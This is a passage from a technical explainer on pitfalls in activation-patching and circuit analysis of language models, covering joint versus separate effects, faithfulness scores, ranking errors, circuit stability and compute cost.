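| What can this part do alone? | Restoring effect: v(A alone) − v(none) | 3 |
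| What happens if we remove this whole group? | Joint removal effect: v(all) − v(all except the group) | 3 |
| What can this group do alone? | Faithfulness: (v(group) − v(none)) / (v(all) − v(none)) | 3 |
| How should we divide the credit? | Shapley value, or another rule that the researcher states | 2ⁿ for n components, or about 1,000n by sampling |

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count three forward passes, or runs of the model, for a patching experiment: a clean run, a corrupted run and a run with the patch. All components can share the first two, so scoring each additional component takes only one more run.

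### "The top five heads explain 80 percent"

The claim that five heads account for 80 percent of an effect is sound if the researcher patched the heads together and reports whether removing them eliminates 80 percent of the total effect or restoring them recovers 80 percent. If the 80 percent is a sum of five separate scores, it is only a prediction of the joint effect.

Such predictions can fail badly. Mueller and colleagues built circuits for the Mary and John task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B by measuring the exact effect of patching each connection separately. The faithfulness of these circuits differed from 1 by an average of 0.49 across circuit sizes, compared with 0.72 for random circuits and 0.02 for circuits from a gradient-based method. They suggest two possible reasons, which are that exact patching ignores interactions between connections and that they ran it on fewer examples because it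 was slow. In GPT-2 small, the same procedure gave an average difference of only 0.02.

"Only 20 percent is left for the rest" is usually the fallacy from the cancer debate, but one version of it is true. If we write "rest" for all components except the five heads, then

[v(all) − v(rest)] + [v(rest) − v(none)] = total effect

The first bracket is the joint removal effect of the five heads, and the second is the restoring effect of the rest. So if removing the five eliminates 80 percent of the behavior, the rest produce exactly 20 percent alone. That 20 percent does not limit how much of the behavior would be lost by removing the rest. In the 144-head knockout, for example, the heads outside the circuit had a restoring share of −29 percent, but removing them still eliminated 39 percent of the behavior.

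### "A score near zero means the part is not involved"

A removal effect near zero shows that the rest of the model can do without the part on the tested prompts. The part may still be involved in the behavior, because a backup component may compensate for its removal or its effects may cancel across prompts.

The patch may also leave the relevant information unchanged. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from a small compiled transformer that computes what proportion of the preceding characters are x's. The program uses one of its connections only to get each character's position, which is the same for every input. Patching in the connection's value from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys information the program needs.

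A claim that a component is not involved is much stronger if the component's score is near zero in both directions, on individual prompts, with more than one baseline, and after likely substitutes are removed. In the "(A and B) or C" example, A's scores are zero until C is removed.

### "This part matters twice as much as that one"

A component's importance score holds for a particular intervention, baseline and scale. If removing A lowers the logit difference by 2 and removing B lowers it by 1, then removing A does twice as much damage to the logit difference. The ratio may be different for probabilities, and patching in the other direction may reverse which component matters more. For example, the name mover L9H9 matters more than 100 times as much as L5H5 when measured by denoising, but about a quarter as much when measured by noising.

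Effects also vary between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Suppose two components have mean effects of 2 and 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. If the effects are independent and normally distributed, the component with the smaller mean will have the larger effect on about 19 percent of prompts.

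### Ranking components and then removing them

Suppose the behavior score gains 6 if A, B, or both work, 2 if C works, and 1 for each of D and E that works. The intact network scores 10.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Restoring effect | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A researcher who wants to prune the network to three components, and ranks them by removal effect, will keep C, D and E. Removing A or B alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the network's score from 10 to 4. Ranking by restoring effect keeps A, B and C, for a score of 8. Keeping A, C and D would give 9, because B duplicates A.

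If the researcher instead wants to stop the behavior, disabling the three components with the largest removal effects (C, D and E) lowers the score only to 6, while disabling just A and B lowers it to 4. Similarly, if A and B both store a fact, editing it in A leaves the old version in B.

Remeasuring the effects after each removal solves the problem here, because B's removal effect rises to 6 once A is gone. For n components, this takes up to n(n + 1)/2 patched runs per prompt. For the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, that is up to 12,246 runs, compared with 156 when each component is tested only once.

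### "The circuit recovers 100 percent, so it is complete"

If the total effect is positive, a circuit's faithfulness exceeds 100 percent exactly when v(circuit) is greater than v(all). In that case, everything outside the circuit, taken together, lowers the score when the circuit is working.

Suppose four heads each add 2 to the logit difference and a fifth subtracts 4, so the total effect is 4. A circuit of the four helpful heads scores 8, or 200 percent of the total effect. A circuit of two helpful heads scores 4, or 100 percent, although it omits the other two and the opposing head. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case and call it an unsolved problem.

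Scores can far exceed 100 percent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 348 percent for a circuit that handles one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition between methods, lists a baseline method whose circuits for the Mary and John task in Gemma-2 2B averaged 320 percent across circuit sizes.

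Higher is better on that measure, which makes sense when the goal is to find components that help. When the goal is to explain the whole mechanism, Mueller and colleagues instead recommend measuring how far faithfulness is from 100 percent at each circuit size. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that this penalizes methods for correctly finding opposing components. In the example, the opposing head has the largest effect, so a method that ranks heads by the size of their effects picks it first. A circuit with only that head has a faithfulness of −100 percent, and adding one helpful head raises it only to −50 percent.

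*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) therefore distinguishes faithfulness from completeness. A circuit is complete if it includes every important component, even those that inhibit the behavior. The paper describes a test by Wang and colleagues, who removed the same components from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. This comparison can reveal a missing backup. If a circuit contains only one head of an OR pair, removing that head eliminates the circuit's output but not the model's.

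The test cannot detect components missing from the circuit if their effects cancel. In the five-head example, removing one of the circuit's two heads lowers both the circuit's score and the model's from 4 to 2, and removing both heads lowers both scores to 0. To find the missing heads, a researcher has to remove only some of the heads outside the circuit. For example, removing only the opposing head raises the model's score from 4 to 8.

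An average near 100 percent can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Wang and colleagues reported 87 percent for their Mary and John circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 percent, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 83 percent, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 238 percent, because the second percentage comes from dividing by only 0.1.

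### Would another analyst find the same circuit?

Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, in three models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.561, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

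Changing the analysis can matter much more. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent. A fixed rule turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator, and 73 percent of pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statement placed the behavior mainly in early layers, and the second most common placed it mainly in late layers.

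Some of this disagreement is only about circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, 27 percent of pairs gave conflicting answers about which layers dominate, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information about where the behavior is, but two careful analysts could still easily contradict each other.

Different circuits do not always mean different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. But Mahale found almost no functional agreement between circuits, probably because Makou and colleagues changed only the inputs, while Mahale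 also changed the baseline, the discovery method and the metric, which partly changed the question being tested.

Finding a component consistently across analysis settings is better evidence that it matters than finding it in one circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes reporting how often each connection appears across a range of settings, which separates stable connections from those that depend on the analyst's choices.

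### What to report, and what it costs

| Practice | Forward passes per prompt pair | In GPT-2 small (156 heads and MLP layers) |
|---|---|---|
| State the baseline, prompts and scale | none | none |
| Score every component in one direction | n + 2 | 158 |
| Score every component in the other direction too | n more | 156 more |
| Measure the joint effect of a group | 1 more | 1 more |
| Test every pair in a group of k | k(k − 1)/2 more | 45 more for ten heads |
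| Estimate uncertainty from saved scores | none | none |

Stating the baseline, prompts and scale requires no extra computation. The logits from one run are enough to compute the result on several scales, but trying a second baseline requires repeating the patched runs.

Patching in both directions roughly doubles the computation. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size and found that circuits identified by denoising alone matched the model less well than those identified by noising or by both directions combined. With a gradient-based method, noising alone was also clearly worse than the combination.

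Measuring the joint effect gives the most information for the compute it takes, because one extra run per prompt shows whether the separate scores add up. For the eleven heads in GPT-2 small from the first section, the line "separate effects sum to 0.67, joint effect 1.30" would be enough. Smaller groups of components, inside and outside the proposed circuit, need the same check.

Scoring connections instead of components takes far more compute. Mahale counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, and according to Méloux and colleagues, exact scores require two forward passes per connection for each prompt, or about 65,000 passes per prompt. It therefore makes sense to shortlist connections with gradient-based estimates first.

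A researcher who saves the score for each prompt can estimate the uncertainty across prompts without extra runs. When the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±10 percent of the mean. But if the researcher scores 144 heads, the highest score is partly high by luck, which this interval doesn't account for. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) suggests dividing the allowed error rate by the number of components tested. For 144 heads, this makes the intervals about 1.8 times as wide, so the same precision takes more than three times as many prompts. An alternative that takes less compute is to choose the top heads on one set of prompts and measure their joint effect on another.

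Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they look good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results. With a version that adapts to how much the scores vary, 102 prompt pairs (about 300 forward passes) were enough to establish that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90 percent of the Mary and John behavior on average. A simpler version needed 1,875 pairs.

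These guarantees apply to scores that Asiaee clips to between 0 and 100 percent, so a prompt with 300 percent recovery counts as 100. Clipped scores can show that a circuit recovers enough, but they hide recovery above 100 percent. A report should therefore also give the unclipped scores, as *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, does for values below zero.
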